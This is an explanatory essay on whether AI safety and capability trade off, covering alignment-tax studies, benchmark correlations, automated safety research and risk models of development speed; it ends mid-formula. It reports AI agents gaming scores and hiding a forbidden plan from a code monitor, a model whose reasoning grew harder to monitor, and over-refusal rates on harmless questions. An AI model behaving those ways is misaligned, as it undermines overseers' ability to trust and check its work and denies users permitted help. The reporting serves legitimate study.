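# AI safety and AI capability progress in governance: complementary or opposed?

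## What does it mean to call safety and capability a false dichotomy?

Governments, AI companies and international bodies disagree about whether making artificial intelligence (AI) safe and making it more capable help or hinder each other. Many advocates of international AI rules call the choice between safety and capability a false dichotomy, meaning that it presents two options as incompatible and as the only ones available when people could combine them or choose something else. This claim is hard to assess, partly because the people who make it have different pairs of options in mind.

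AI safety is the work and rules meant to prevent serious harm from AI systems, whether by accident, misuse or loss of human control. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of research prepared with advisers from over 30 countries and international organisations, similarly defines a safe system as one unlikely to cause harm through misuse or malfunction. It distinguishes safety from security, which is resistance to technical interference such as cyberattacks. But *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda from a conference of AI scientists, uses "safe" to mean trustworthy, reliable and secure. The broader the definition, the easier it is to find some safety measure that requires almost no sacrifice, and also one that requires a great deal.

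Capability is what an AI system can do, whether or not it does so safely. A model gains capability when it gets better at writing malicious software, just as it does when it gets better at summarising medical records. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose systems at a given date. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (World Internet Conference, 2026) does not define the frontier by a fixed model size or amount of training computing power, so the models that count as frontier change as the technology advances.

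International AI governance covers the agreements, standards and institutions that states and other actors use to try to manage AI across borders. The World Internet Conference's version consists of cooperation on testing models, verifying commitments, responding to incidents and building expertise in countries that lack it. Its rationale is that the risks spread across platforms, sectors and borders.

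What governments give up through such cooperation depends on how safety relates to capability. If the two support each other, a government can pursue both under one policy and invite its rivals to join out of self-interest. If they compete, each safety rule sacrifices some capability, and a state that fears a rival will hesitate to adopt one alone. Voters seem willing to accept some loss. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* (2026), reports that four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if development slows.

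### The form of the fallacy

Critics object to an argument that runs roughly as follows. A country either advances AI capability or makes AI safe. It must not give up capability, so it must give up safety. If "either/or" means "exactly one of the two", the conclusion follows, and the fault lies in the first premise. If "or" allows for both, the conclusion does not follow.

The dichotomy can be false in two ways. The options are not mutually exclusive if some policy secures both safety and capability, and they are not exhaustive if there is another option. For example, a country cannot both race at full speed and stop, but it does neither if it trains no frontier models and spends its money on using existing ones.

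One counterexample is enough to refute the premise that a country must choose between safety and capability. But it doesn't show how much of one a country must give up to get more of the other. A household that can pay for both rent and food still can't spend the same pound on both. Economists call this a trade-off, and it can be steep even when no one faces an all-or-nothing choice. Much of the rhetoric about false dichotomies moves from "we need not choose only one" to "we can have more of one without giving up any of the other", which is a further claim that needs its own argument.

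### Technical, economic and political claims

The phrase also runs together three claims about different things.

The technical claim is about whether safety work makes AI systems more or less capable. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) collects several findings that safety measures can reduce what a model can do. El-Mhamdi and colleagues, for example, find trade-offs between security and performance and between privacy and accuracy, and Glukhov and colleagues find that defending against attackers who infer what they want from a model's answers makes the model less useful. These results concern particular pairs of properties, so they do not show that safety work in general weakens a model. Safety work can also make systems more capable. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) gives the example of research that makes systems follow their users' instructions, which helps people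 use AI for defence.

The economic claim is about whether safety and capability compete for money, time and market position. The clearest recent example is Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay of at least six weeks to the pre-training of its next flagship model, the long and expensive stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), dozens of engineers who had worked on capability had already moved to safety, monitoring and related teams, and more than 100 other employees were following. That time and staff went to safety rather than capability, however the technical question is answered.

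The relationship between safety and market position is less clear. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, a group that campaigns against monopoly, told Tom's Hardware, in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, that many of the industry's safety worries are sincere. He also sees the large American developers as commercially vulnerable to cheaper models that anyone can download. A rule that slows a leading firm may slow its challengers more. In that case, safety and commercial advantage would align for that firm, though hardly for its customers.

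The political claim is that a state, or a summit of states, must choose between a safety agenda and a capability agenda. *Colliding AI Governance Narratives* (Internet Governance Project, 2026) comes close to asserting this. It contrasts a safety narrative of slower development and collective control with a race narrative of national acceleration, and describes their policy implications as "in direct conflict". Its evidence is the conduct of the United States in the summer of 2026. An executive order of 2 June praised the country's refusal to burden its AI industry with regulation, but also asked companies to give the government access to new frontier models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other partners. On 12 June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.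 The ban ended on 30 June.

That record shows that one administration failed to combine the agendas coherently, but it doesn't show that nobody could. The Internet Governance Project itself prefers a third narrative, in which AI develops under ordinary market constraints like the rest of the digital economy. People worried about catastrophe also disagree about what the safety agenda requires. In November 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* described an ongoing debate over whether to persuade developers to stop advancing capabilities or to keep the most responsible developers in the lead.

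Settling one of these claims does not settle the others. Suppose a laboratory builds a tool that finds errors in a model's reasoning and makes the model both safer and better at mathematics. Safety and capability are technically complementary in this case, but the engineers still could not spend the months they used to build the tool on other work. A government may be able to subsidise both safety and capability work.

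### How two things can be complements and still compete

Two goods are complements when more of one raises the value of the other, but there can still be a trade-off between them. For example, suppose a society has 100 units of effort to divide between capability, C, and safety, S, and the value it gets from AI is C × S.

| Capability (C) | Safety (S) | Value (C × S) |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10 | 900 |
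| 80 | 20 | 1,600 |
| 50 | 50 | 2,500 |

Suppose total value is capability (C) multiplied by safety (S), and the two must add up to 100. They are complements because each extra unit of safety adds C to the total, so safety is worth more when there is more capability to protect. They also trade off, because every unit of safety takes a unit from capability. Moving one unit from capability to safety changes the total by C − S − 1, which is a gain of 79 when C is 90 and S is 10, but a loss of 1 when both are 50. A society that starts at 90/10 should therefore move to 50/50, even though it gives up 40 units of capability. A company that earns money only from capability would lose from that shift, which is one reason it may not happen by itself even if it benefits society as a whole.

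The 50/50 result comes from the formula and is not a recommendation. If capability counted for much more, for example if value equaled C^0.9 × S^0.1, the two would still be complements, but the best split would be 90/10. Complementarity is a reason for a government to want some of each, but it provides very little guidance on how much.

To add the technical claim to the same example, suppose each unit of safety work also adds 0.3 units of capability. A 90/10 split now yields 93 units of capability, and an 80/20 split yields 86. Safety work improves the systems, but moving effort into it still leaves them less capable than they would have been. The trade-off in capability would vanish only if each unit of safety work added at least one unit of capability. If safety work reduced capability, researchers would call this an alignment tax, meaning the loss of performance, time or money that comes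 from making a system behave as intended.

Growth can hide this tradeoff. If the society has 120 units, it can keep capability at 90 and triple safety to 30, for a value of 2,700. Everyone can then truthfully report progress on both safety and capability. But the 20 new units could have gone to capability, and a rival may have made that choice.

### The history of the phrase in AI governance

In early 2023 Siddarth, Huang and Wang launched the Collective Intelligence Project, an incubator for new ways of governing technology, with a paper on what they called the transformative technology trilemma. The trilemma is between progress (advancing technological capabilities), participation (public input and self-determination) and safety (avoiding disproportionate risks). They describe three failures, each of which sacrifices one value to another while keeping a basic level of the third. "Capitalist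 acceleration" gives up safety for progress, as when start-ups use gene editing on pathogens. "Authoritarian technocracy" gives up participation for safety, as with total surveillance. "Shared stagnation" gives up progress for participation. Siddarth, Huang and Wang attribute the supposed trade-offs to the assumptions of rival camps and look for a "fourth path" to all three values. They accept that some trade-offs will remain, and want people to settle those with evidence about outcomes and preferences.

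In August 2023, the political scientist Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman, then head of Inflection AI, wrote in *The AI power paradox* that the debate was trapped in a "dangerous false dilemma" between using AI to expand national power and stifling it to avoid its risks (Bremmer and Suleyman, 2023). They proposed new international bodies to limit risks to global stability without choking off innovation. But they also observed that China and the United States both see AI as a zero-sum game, in which a pause amounts to unilateral disarmament. This is the main difficulty for their argument, because even a false dilemma can govern what states do if each expects the other to act on it.

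The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Daniel Privitera, who directs a research centre on AI risk, addressed the trilemma in TIME shortly before the first AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023. They called the either-or picture inaccurate and told governments that "we do not have to choose". They conceded that pursuing any one value alone has drawbacks. Restricting the release of model code, for example, may keep dangerous tools from misuse, but it also concentrates power in a few companies. They proposed that the public should share in overseeing powerful AI but need not have direct access to it. This solves part of the problem, but their case is weaker on progress. They want to license developers and track AI chips worldwide, partly because governments might some day have to choose safety over progress by slowing or pausing certain kinds of AI development.

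By September 2025 the claim had shifted again. *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries* (Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan, 2025), published by the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, argued that safety and security are conditions of sustainable innovation in Africa, Asia and Latin America, mainly because they build the trust that users and investors need. Safety here includes protection against bias and labour-market disruption, and innovation means the adoption of AI in a developing economy, so both terms are far removed from frontier models. The argument could be right about a payment service in Kenya without settling whether safety testing delays a laboratory in San Francisco by six months.

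The phrase came into wide use in 2026. The legal scholar Herbosch (2026), in *Beyond the False Dichotomy*, rejected the choice between innovation and safety and favoured narrow procedural safeguards, such as good documentation and clear accountability, that would make AI much safer while hindering innovation little. Walker (2026), Google's president of global affairs, criticised a different pair, the "false choice between over-regulation and no regulation". The venture capital firm a16z objects to "false choices" between innovation and safety, and between federal leadership and the rights of states. The phrase now has such varied users that it no longer identifies a policy.

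The separate dispute between "AI ethics" and "AI safety" has also been called a false binary. *Views on AI Aren't Binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) traces wider attention to that dispute to March 2023, when an open letter asked laboratories to pause training frontier systems and researchers concerned with existing harms objected that it focused on speculative ones. Both camps want to prevent harm but differ over which harms deserve attention, whereas the dispute about safety and capability is over how to weigh preventing harm against building more powerful systems.

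### Three positions

One argument that safety and capability are complementary is that people, firms and governments gain nothing from an AI capability they are afraid to rely on. Bengio and colleagues expect misuse, malfunctions and wider disruption to erode trust and impede adoption. On this view, a country that neglects safety loses much of what it hoped to gain from capability, so even a government interested only in growth has reason to pay for safety.

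A good argument that safety and capability progress are opposed is that faster development leaves less time for safety work. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) considers a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that matches people across most intellectual tasks, that doubles the pace of development. Safety researchers would then have half as long to use AI systems at each level of ability before better ones replaced them. They would do less safety work at each level, and so less in total by the time AI reached a dangerous level. Competition would also draw people and computing away from safety in the meantime. A more formal argument appears in *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), which reports a proof by Panigrahy and Sharan that a safe and trusted system cannot be an AGI, though the proof holds only under their definitions of safety, trust and AGI.

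Others answer that whether safety and capability conflict depends on the capability and the safety measure. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) argue that some policies reduce risk while barely hindering innovation, above all building up the government's own expertise and access to information, whereas a treaty against frontier development would have serious downsides. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* argues that automated research could speed up both defensive and offensive capabilities, but that safety may be harder to speed up because it is harder to measure. A new model can also improve on one safety measure and get worse on another. Tom's Hardware reports that in OpenAI's internal test of computer use, the share of outcomes in which the model misbehaved fell from 18.8% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 3.4% with the newer GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI also found that Astra's written reasoning,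 which developers read to check the model's behavior, had become harder to monitor.

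## Does safety research make AI systems more capable, and does capability help safety?

Some safety research makes AI systems more capable and some less, depending heavily on how researchers do the work. Safety and capability can be related in four ways, and there is a documented case of each.

Some work can improve both safety and capability. Training a model to do what its users ask, for example, makes it easier to control and more useful. Safety training can also reduce capability, as when a model trained to refuse dangerous requests gets worse at mathematics. Some safety properties have little to do with capability. One is calibration, or how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. When a well-calibrated model is 70% sure, it is right about 70% of the time. More accurate models are barely better calibrated than less accurate ones. Other safety work needs a capable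 model, either to study or to use as a tool. Researchers have used one of Anthropic's Claude models to search for ways to make other models less deceptive, which involves reading papers, writing code and running experiments.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The best-known work that serves both safety and capability is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Researchers first developed it for simulated robots and Atari games. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied it to GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model, and called the result InstructGPT.

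GPT-3 had learned to predict the next piece of text on web pages, not to answer requests. When the researchers asked it what a list in some computer code was for, it replied with four multiple-choice options, presumably because the question looked like part of an exam. The researchers' training had three steps.

1. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to sample prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate answers of this kind. This stage used about 13,000 prompts.
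2. For about 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked several answers from best to worst, usually between four and nine. The researchers used the rankings to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a score. The gap between two scores represents the odds that a person would prefer one answer to the other. A gap of 1 means a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 means 88%.
3. The model from step 1 answered prompts from a third set of about 31,000. The reward model scored each answer, and an algorithm adjusted the answering model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

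The reward model only approximates human judgement, so a model trained against it for long enough can learn to score well without answering well. To limit this, Ouyang and colleagues subtracted a penalty for moving too far from the model of step 1. In full, step 3 tries to maximise:

score − β × (drift from the step 1 model) + γ × (fit to GPT-3's original training text)

The researchers choose β and γ, which set how much the last two terms count.

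Contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time when both models had 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned. They also preferred the answers of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the full-size GPT-3. On tasks that called for using only the supplied text, InstructGPT's answers included invented information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. InstructGPT also produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when prompted to be respectful, but it was no less biased.

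There was also an alignment tax. With γ set to zero, the model did worse than GPT-3 on several public tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Setting γ above zero, which kept the model training on its original text, reduced these losses on every test without making contractors like the answers any less. The model then beat GPT-3 on one test of common-sense sentence completion, but it still lagged in reading comprehension and translation. Raising β, which seems the simpler fix, never fully recovered the losses on reading comprehension.

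The final InstructGPT run used 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, a measure of total calculation, compared with 3,640 for GPT-3's original training. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, spending more on alignment would be more cost-effective than training a larger model. In this unusual case, improving alignment did not require a trade-off in capability. That may not last, because further effort may bring much smaller gains once every developer uses RLHF.

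It's also debatable how much of this was safety research. During training, the researchers had contractors put helpfulness first even when a user's request was potentially harmful. InstructGPT therefore followed harmful instructions as well as harmless ones, and when told to be toxic it was much more toxic than GPT-3. RLHF in this form reduces the danger from a system that ignores what its users want, but it does little about users who want something dangerous.

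### What safety training has cost since 2025

The alignment tax became a prominent problem again with reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before answering. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied an open reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. They trained it further on one of two sets of 1,000 safety examples. The first set, DirectRefusal, paired harmful questions with a short stock thought and a flat refusal. The second, drawn from the SafeChain dataset, contained long reasoning about the request. They measured the model's accuracy on three mathematics and science tests, and how often it gave harmful answers to a set of 1,000 test questions.

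| Stage of training | Average accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then safety training with DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| Then safety training with SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

The first two rows show that reasoning training raised accuracy by 23 points but more than tripled the share of harmful answers. That loss of safety is as important as the accuracy later lost to safety training. DirectRefusal removed nearly all the harmful answers but left the model less accurate than it was before reasoning training. SafeChain lowered accuracy by only 7 points but removed only about half of the harmful answers.

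SafeChain training had uneven results on two other models of the same size. One lost only 1 point on a graduate-level science test, and its share of harmful answers fell from 50.7% to 42.1%. The other lost 8 points, and its share of harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%.

Later work casts doubt on Huang and colleagues' view that the trade-off seemed unavoidable, at least when safety training follows reasoning training. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, suspected that much of the damage came from training a model on text that another model or a person had written. They had the model put each safety example into its own words before training on it. Their 7-billion-parameter test model started with an average accuracy of 57.8%. Ordinary training on three safety datasets cut this to between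 18.5% and 40.7%, whereas training on the reworded examples left it between 42.3% and 48.7%. Average safety scores stayed above 96% either way. Rewording the examples greatly reduced the loss of accuracy, but the remaining loss of 9 to 16 points is still substantial.

Xie and colleagues also found that ten examples were enough to make the model refuse harmful requests effectively. They suggest that the model already had the relevant knowledge and that safety training mainly activates it. If so, part of the tax comes from training that the model doesn't need.

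Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, claim to have eliminated the tax on models from 1.5 billion to 671 billion parameters. They define the tax as the drop in reasoning performance after safety training, or zero if performance improves. At each training step, their method compares the change that would make the model safer with the change that would make it reason better. If the two conflict, the method removes the part of the safety change that works against reasoning. For example, if the safety change would move the model three units in a direction that doesn't affect reasoning and one unit in a direction that harms it, the method keeps only the three units.

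The mathematical guarantee is narrower than the claim because it holds only approximately, for small training steps, and covers only the kinds of reasoning in the training data. Sun and colleagues also acknowledge that when safety training conflicts severely with reasoning, little of the safety change remains, so preserving reasoning can still weaken safety training. They reduce this problem by favouring reasoning examples that conflict least with safety, but this may give less protection to the kinds of reasoning that safety training is most likely to damage.

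An alignment tax can also take the form of unnecessary refusals. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) measures how often models refuse questions about culture in 16 countries. Models trained to follow instructions refused 23.9% of sensitive questions and 12.4% of harmless ones, a difference of 11.5 points. In some cases a model refused even though its internal probabilities matched the human data, so it had the knowledge to answer. The tax did not reliably rise or fall with model size, but within two model families, refusals rose with each successive stage of training. Whether all 11.5 points count as a loss depends on how many of the sensitive questions a model should answer.

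Monitoring a model costs money even if it doesn't change the model's abilities. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes a system that checks for misaligned behaviour whenever outside customers use the model with tools. OpenAI reports a "significant compute cost" for this system but gives no figure.

Surveys of this research disagree about whether some loss of capability is inevitable. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) uses the word "inevitably" in its definition of the safety tax and reports that a slight loss remained even with methods designed to reduce it. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends measuring safety and usefulness together without assuming that one must fall. The second approach is better because the measured tax on reasoning ranges from zero to about 40 points depending on the method. But most of these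 figures come from open models much smaller than frontier models, so they are poor evidence of how much capability the leading companies' models lose.

Even a small alignment tax can matter if competitors can avoid it. Ouyang and colleagues warned in 2022 that developers might not adopt a technique with a high tax. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) makes the same point in support of its own method, which adds artificial text to a model's initial training data to improve its later behaviour. The method needs no new algorithm and seems to have only a marginal effect on general capabilities.

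### Which safety tests track capability

If safety improved automatically as models became more capable, developers could largely leave it to capability research. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested how far safety scores and capability rise together. The title refers to presenting ordinary capability gains as safety progress.

The researchers began with the results of 26 chat models on 12 standard tests, or benchmarks, of abilities such as mathematics, medical knowledge and common sense. They put the results on the same scale and used a statistical method called principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of tests that best separated the models. That combination accounted for 71% of the variation, and each model's result on it became its capability score. The researchers then ranked the models by this score and by each safety benchmark, with a higher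 result always meaning safer. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, −100% means one is the reverse of the other, and zero means they have no consistent relation.

| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, for research on supervising AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
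| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Hard science questions, for research on supervising AI | 77.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts designed to defeat safeguards | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's view | −66.8% |
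| WMDP, biosecurity part | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so ETHICS tracks general capability more closely than a typical capability benchmark does. Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 40% as low and concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks tracked capability closely. They also cautiously suggested that tests of what a model knows about ethics tend to track capability, while tests of how it behaves may not.

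Whether safety appears to improve with capability can depend on the measure. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy in language models because it depends on accuracy as well as calibration. A measure of calibration error alone had a correlation of 20.1%. A developer that reported only the Brier score could train a larger model and announce better calibration without having worked on it. Ren and colleagues accuse Google DeepMind of a similar mistake. The company reported results on part of a bias test as a safety measure, although the test's designers had included that part for comparison and its correlation with capability was 76.8%.

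The benchmarks can still be useful despite these correlations, because a model that repeats fewer misconceptions is safer in at least one respect, whatever the cause. Ren and colleagues accept that a real safety property correlated with capability will probably improve as models become more capable, so they conclude that safety researchers should work on problems that won't go away by themselves.

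Another objection is that researchers often hold the model fixed when they test a safety method. In work on supervising AI, for example, a weaker judge may try to get correct answers from a stronger model on GPQA. Better models score higher on GPQA, but that doesn't invalidate a comparison between two ways of supervising the same model. Ren and colleagues reply that such conventions rarely last, because once a benchmark becomes popular, developers have a strong incentive to raise their scores by building a better model. They cite image recognition research, where early measures controlled for general performance and later work dropped the control.

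The correlations also describe models from 2024 and earlier, and targeted training can change them. Capability gains had not solved sycophancy or weak resistance to jailbreaks, but capable models need not always have these problems. OpenAI reports that Astra is much more robust to jailbreaks than its less capable predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and attributes this partly to new safety training.

More recent comparisons differ on whether better reasoning makes a model safer. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), a study of 32 models by Huawei researchers, ranks three reasoning models as the safest and cites this as evidence that reasoning and self-reflection help. But comparing finished models can't separate the effect of reasoning from that of whatever safety training each developer added. *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026) reports the opposite result for two versions of Phi-4-Reasoning, which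 did well on reasoning benchmarks but significantly worse on safety tasks.

Experiments that change a model's training provide better evidence about cause. *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) reports that training models on mathematics problems made them more willing to comply with harmful requests, and that harder problems had a stronger effect. It attributes part of the effect to effort-saving patterns of reasoning. Together with Huang and colleagues' results, this suggests that reasoning can help a model recognise a harmful request, but only if it is also trained to use reasoning for that purpose.

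GPT-6 Astra's safety results were mixed, and it became more capable of causing harm as its behaviour improved. In simulations of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI recorded roughly half as many warnings of serious misbehaviour for Astra as for Sol. But Astra is the first OpenAI model to reach the company's "Critical" level of cyber capability, meaning that with the right tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. Its reasoning is also harder to monitor, which gives OpenAI a weaker check on the other safety results. These are all OpenAI's own assessments. A company reassured by better results may also release models more freely.

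### Using AI to do safety research

More capable AI may help safety most by doing safety research itself. Wen, Qiu and colleagues argue in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that alignment research has more promising ideas than people to pursue them. They built AI agents to study how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, and report that the agents outperformed human researchers.

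In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner extended this approach to ten known problems, including deception, sycophancy, jailbreaks and hallucination. For each problem, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on a small open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each agent read the literature, proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip and received a score. It could also see what the other agents had tried. The search ran until progress stopped, for at most 48 hours.

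The score measured how much of the gap to a perfect result a method had closed. A model that improved from 40% to 70% on a benchmark, for example, would close half the gap. Each problem had three to five benchmarks, and a method scored zero overall unless it improved all of them. The agents could not copy answers from Claude or any other stronger model, and a monitor read their code before each run. The researchers kept one further benchmark hidden and rejected methods that caused a clear loss on tests of general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

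According to Anthropic's summary, the best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap, depending on the problem. All ten also improved results on the hidden benchmark, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. This design avoids much of the criticism in *Safetywashing* because the agents had to change the behaviour of a fixed model and could not raise their scores by switching to a more capable one.

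The researchers also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety, covering seven of the problems. Claude's best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, the agents closed an average of 85% of the gap, compared with 20% for the human proposals. Chen and colleagues point out that the comparison favours the agents. People had up to eight hours to devise a method but could not revise it after seeing results, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts and so included some luck. The price difference is harder to dismiss, since an agent costs about $4 an hour to run and a human researcher costs $150 an hour.

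Some of these gains may have come with an alignment tax, or loss of capability, that the study was too small to confirm. Anthropic wrote in its summary that Claude found fixes "without degrading capabilities". But instruction-following scores fell for all ten problems, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The methods passed because each test had only a few hundred questions and could detect only a drop of more than about 11 to 13 points. Chen and colleagues say that the check rules out a collapse in capability but does not show that capability is unchanged. If the methods had no effect, the chance of all ten scores falling would be about one in a thousand, the same as getting ten tails in a row. This estimate is rough because the tests shared questions and some of the models, but it is a reason to suspect a real loss.

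In 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%, the researchers caught an agent cheating. Most of these agents retrained the same model, hoping to get a better score by chance. Others tried to copy the format of a benchmark or hide a forbidden plan from the monitor. None of the methods the study reports as its best came from cheating, though a future model might hide cheating better.

A separate experiment came closer to a real development process. Chen and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a somewhat more capable model, before it had received most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions and closed 65% of the gap in an automated audit. Anthropic's full training closed 72% in the released version of Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5's best solution used only about 2,400 training examples.

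It is unclear how far this success would extend. Agents need a score to improve, and no benchmark exists for failures that nobody has noticed or that occur very rarely. Some failures may appear only after days of independent work, so each experiment would be slow. Chen and colleagues therefore share the concern in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that automation may speed up safety work less than capability work.

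### Must safety researchers work at the frontier?

Some developers argue that they can make AI safe only by working with the most capable systems. Ouyang and colleagues made an early version of this argument in the InstructGPT paper, saying that improving current models gives them clear feedback and forces them to "keep pace with progress in machine learning". Keeping pace has become more pressing as models help to build their successors. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) discusses how alignment can keep up and whether models can also speed up alignment research.

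This argument has some merit. Chen and colleagues note that some failures may be new at the frontier, or too minor in weaker models for anyone to have built a test for them. Nobody could have measured how well Astra evades monitoring by studying GPT-3. Capable models are also better research tools, and the agents in the August study required a model that could write and run its own experiments.

But a lot of useful safety research needs much less. Huang and colleagues worked at a university, used open models and ran their safety training on eight chips in about 15 minutes. The methods that the agents developed on small models also worked on models several times larger. This suggests that researchers can develop many ideas on small models and use frontier models only to check them, though it doesn't prove that these methods would work on a frontier model, which is larger still.

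The argument also fails to distinguish using a frontier model from building one. A researcher needs access to Astra to study its failures, but OpenAI could give that access to a university or a government institute. Ordinary access is not enough for some research. Sonnet 5 worked on an unfinished version of Opus 4.8, and some methods change the initial training, so outsiders would need access to the development process for this work. Companies could remove much of this obstacle by sharing early versions under strict security. The need for access doesn't imply that every group with good safety researchers must train its own frontier model.

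If one laboratory is justified in keeping up so that it can study the newest failures, so are its rivals. Suppose laboratory A builds a stronger model and laboratory B builds one to match. If A then moves ahead again for the same reason, B is behind again, and both have new failures to study and have spent less time on the old ones. The same reasoning would support the next step at any level of capability, so it gives neither laboratory a point at which to stop. It also adds to the problem raised in *Against racing to AGI*, that faster development leaves less time for safety work at each level.

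A cautious laboratory can argue that its rivals will advance anyway, so by dropping out it would lose access to the newest systems without slowing anyone down. This defence is reasonable if the laboratory's own releases do little to speed up its rivals, which is hard for outsiders to establish. Even then, it only supports matching its rivals' capabilities. A laboratory whose model is already as capable as any other can study the newest known failures and use the best available tools, so it would need some other reason to build a more capable one.

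## When does faster progress raise or lower total risk?

Faster progress lowers the total risk of catastrophe if most of the danger comes from the years a society spends with dangerous technology, and if protective technology speeds up too. It raises the total risk if haste itself is dangerous, or if people would have used the extra time to learn how to be safe. Economists, philosophers and political scientists have defined these conditions exactly in models. The models show what people who disagree about how fast AI should advance would have to find out, but they can't settle the question because nobody has measured most of the quantities in them.

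### Background risk and transition risk

A society that waits before adopting a powerful technology faces two kinds of risk. Transition risk is the one-off risk of passing to the new technology, and it may shrink if people use the wait to prepare. Background risk accumulates each year one waits, for example from a nuclear war or a pandemic that the new technology might have helped to prevent. The chance of surviving both is

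(1 − b)^T × (1 − q)

where b is the background risk per year, T is the number of years waited and q is the transition risk.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that background risk is 0.1% a year. A slow society waits 50 years, reduces its transition risk to 5%, and has about a 90.4% chance of surviving. A fast society waits only 20 years, faces a transition risk of 8%, and has about a 90.2% chance. The two would be equally likely to survive if the fast society's transition risk were about 7.8%, so the extra 30 years improve the odds only if they cut transition risk by more than about 2.8 percentage points.

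The answer depends heavily on b. The fast path breaks even at a transition risk of 18.3% if b is 0.5% a year, and at 5.3% if b is 0.01% a year. Two people who agree about the dangers of AI can therefore still disagree about speed, because one of them thinks the world without advanced AI is already dangerous. The example also assumes that the new technology ends the background risk. If nuclear war is just as likely afterwards, going faster does not reduce the risk from it.

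### Faster growth through a dangerous period

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, apply similar reasoning to the whole path of technological development. They study existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss. The hazard rate is the chance of such a catastrophe per year, provided that none has happened yet. In their first model it depends only on how advanced technology is, so

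total risk = the sum, over all levels of technology, of hazard rate × time spent at that level

and the chance of survival is e^(−total risk). A society that moves twice as fast spends half as long at each level and halves its total risk. This is true even if the next level is more dangerous than the present one, because the society will have to pass through that level anyway. If it stops for good at a level with any risk at all, it will eventually suffer a catastrophe.

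The result changes if the danger comes from developing new technologies rather than from having them. Trammell and Aschenbrenner allow for this by multiplying the hazard rate by the speed of progress raised to a power, ζ (zeta). To take another example with invented numbers, suppose a society must pass through 30 levels of technology, normally spends a year at each, and faces a 1% hazard rate at that speed.

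| ζ | Hazard per year at double speed | Survival at normal speed | Survival at double speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 74% | 86% |
| 1 | 2% | 74% | 74% |
| 2 | 4% | 74% | 55% |

When ζ is 0, all the risk comes from the state society is in, and faster progress lowers total risk. When ζ is 1, each new technology carries a fixed risk whenever someone develops it, and speed doesn't change the total. When ζ is above 1, developing two technologies at once is more dangerous than developing them one after the other. That could be true of AI if developers learn from each model how to make the next one safer, since they have less time to learn when models come closer together. Nobody has measured ζ for AI, and much of the dispute over whether to slow down is about its value.

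So far nothing explains why technology should ever become safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore add a planner who can give up consumption to reduce risk. The hazard rate becomes

constant × A^α × x^β

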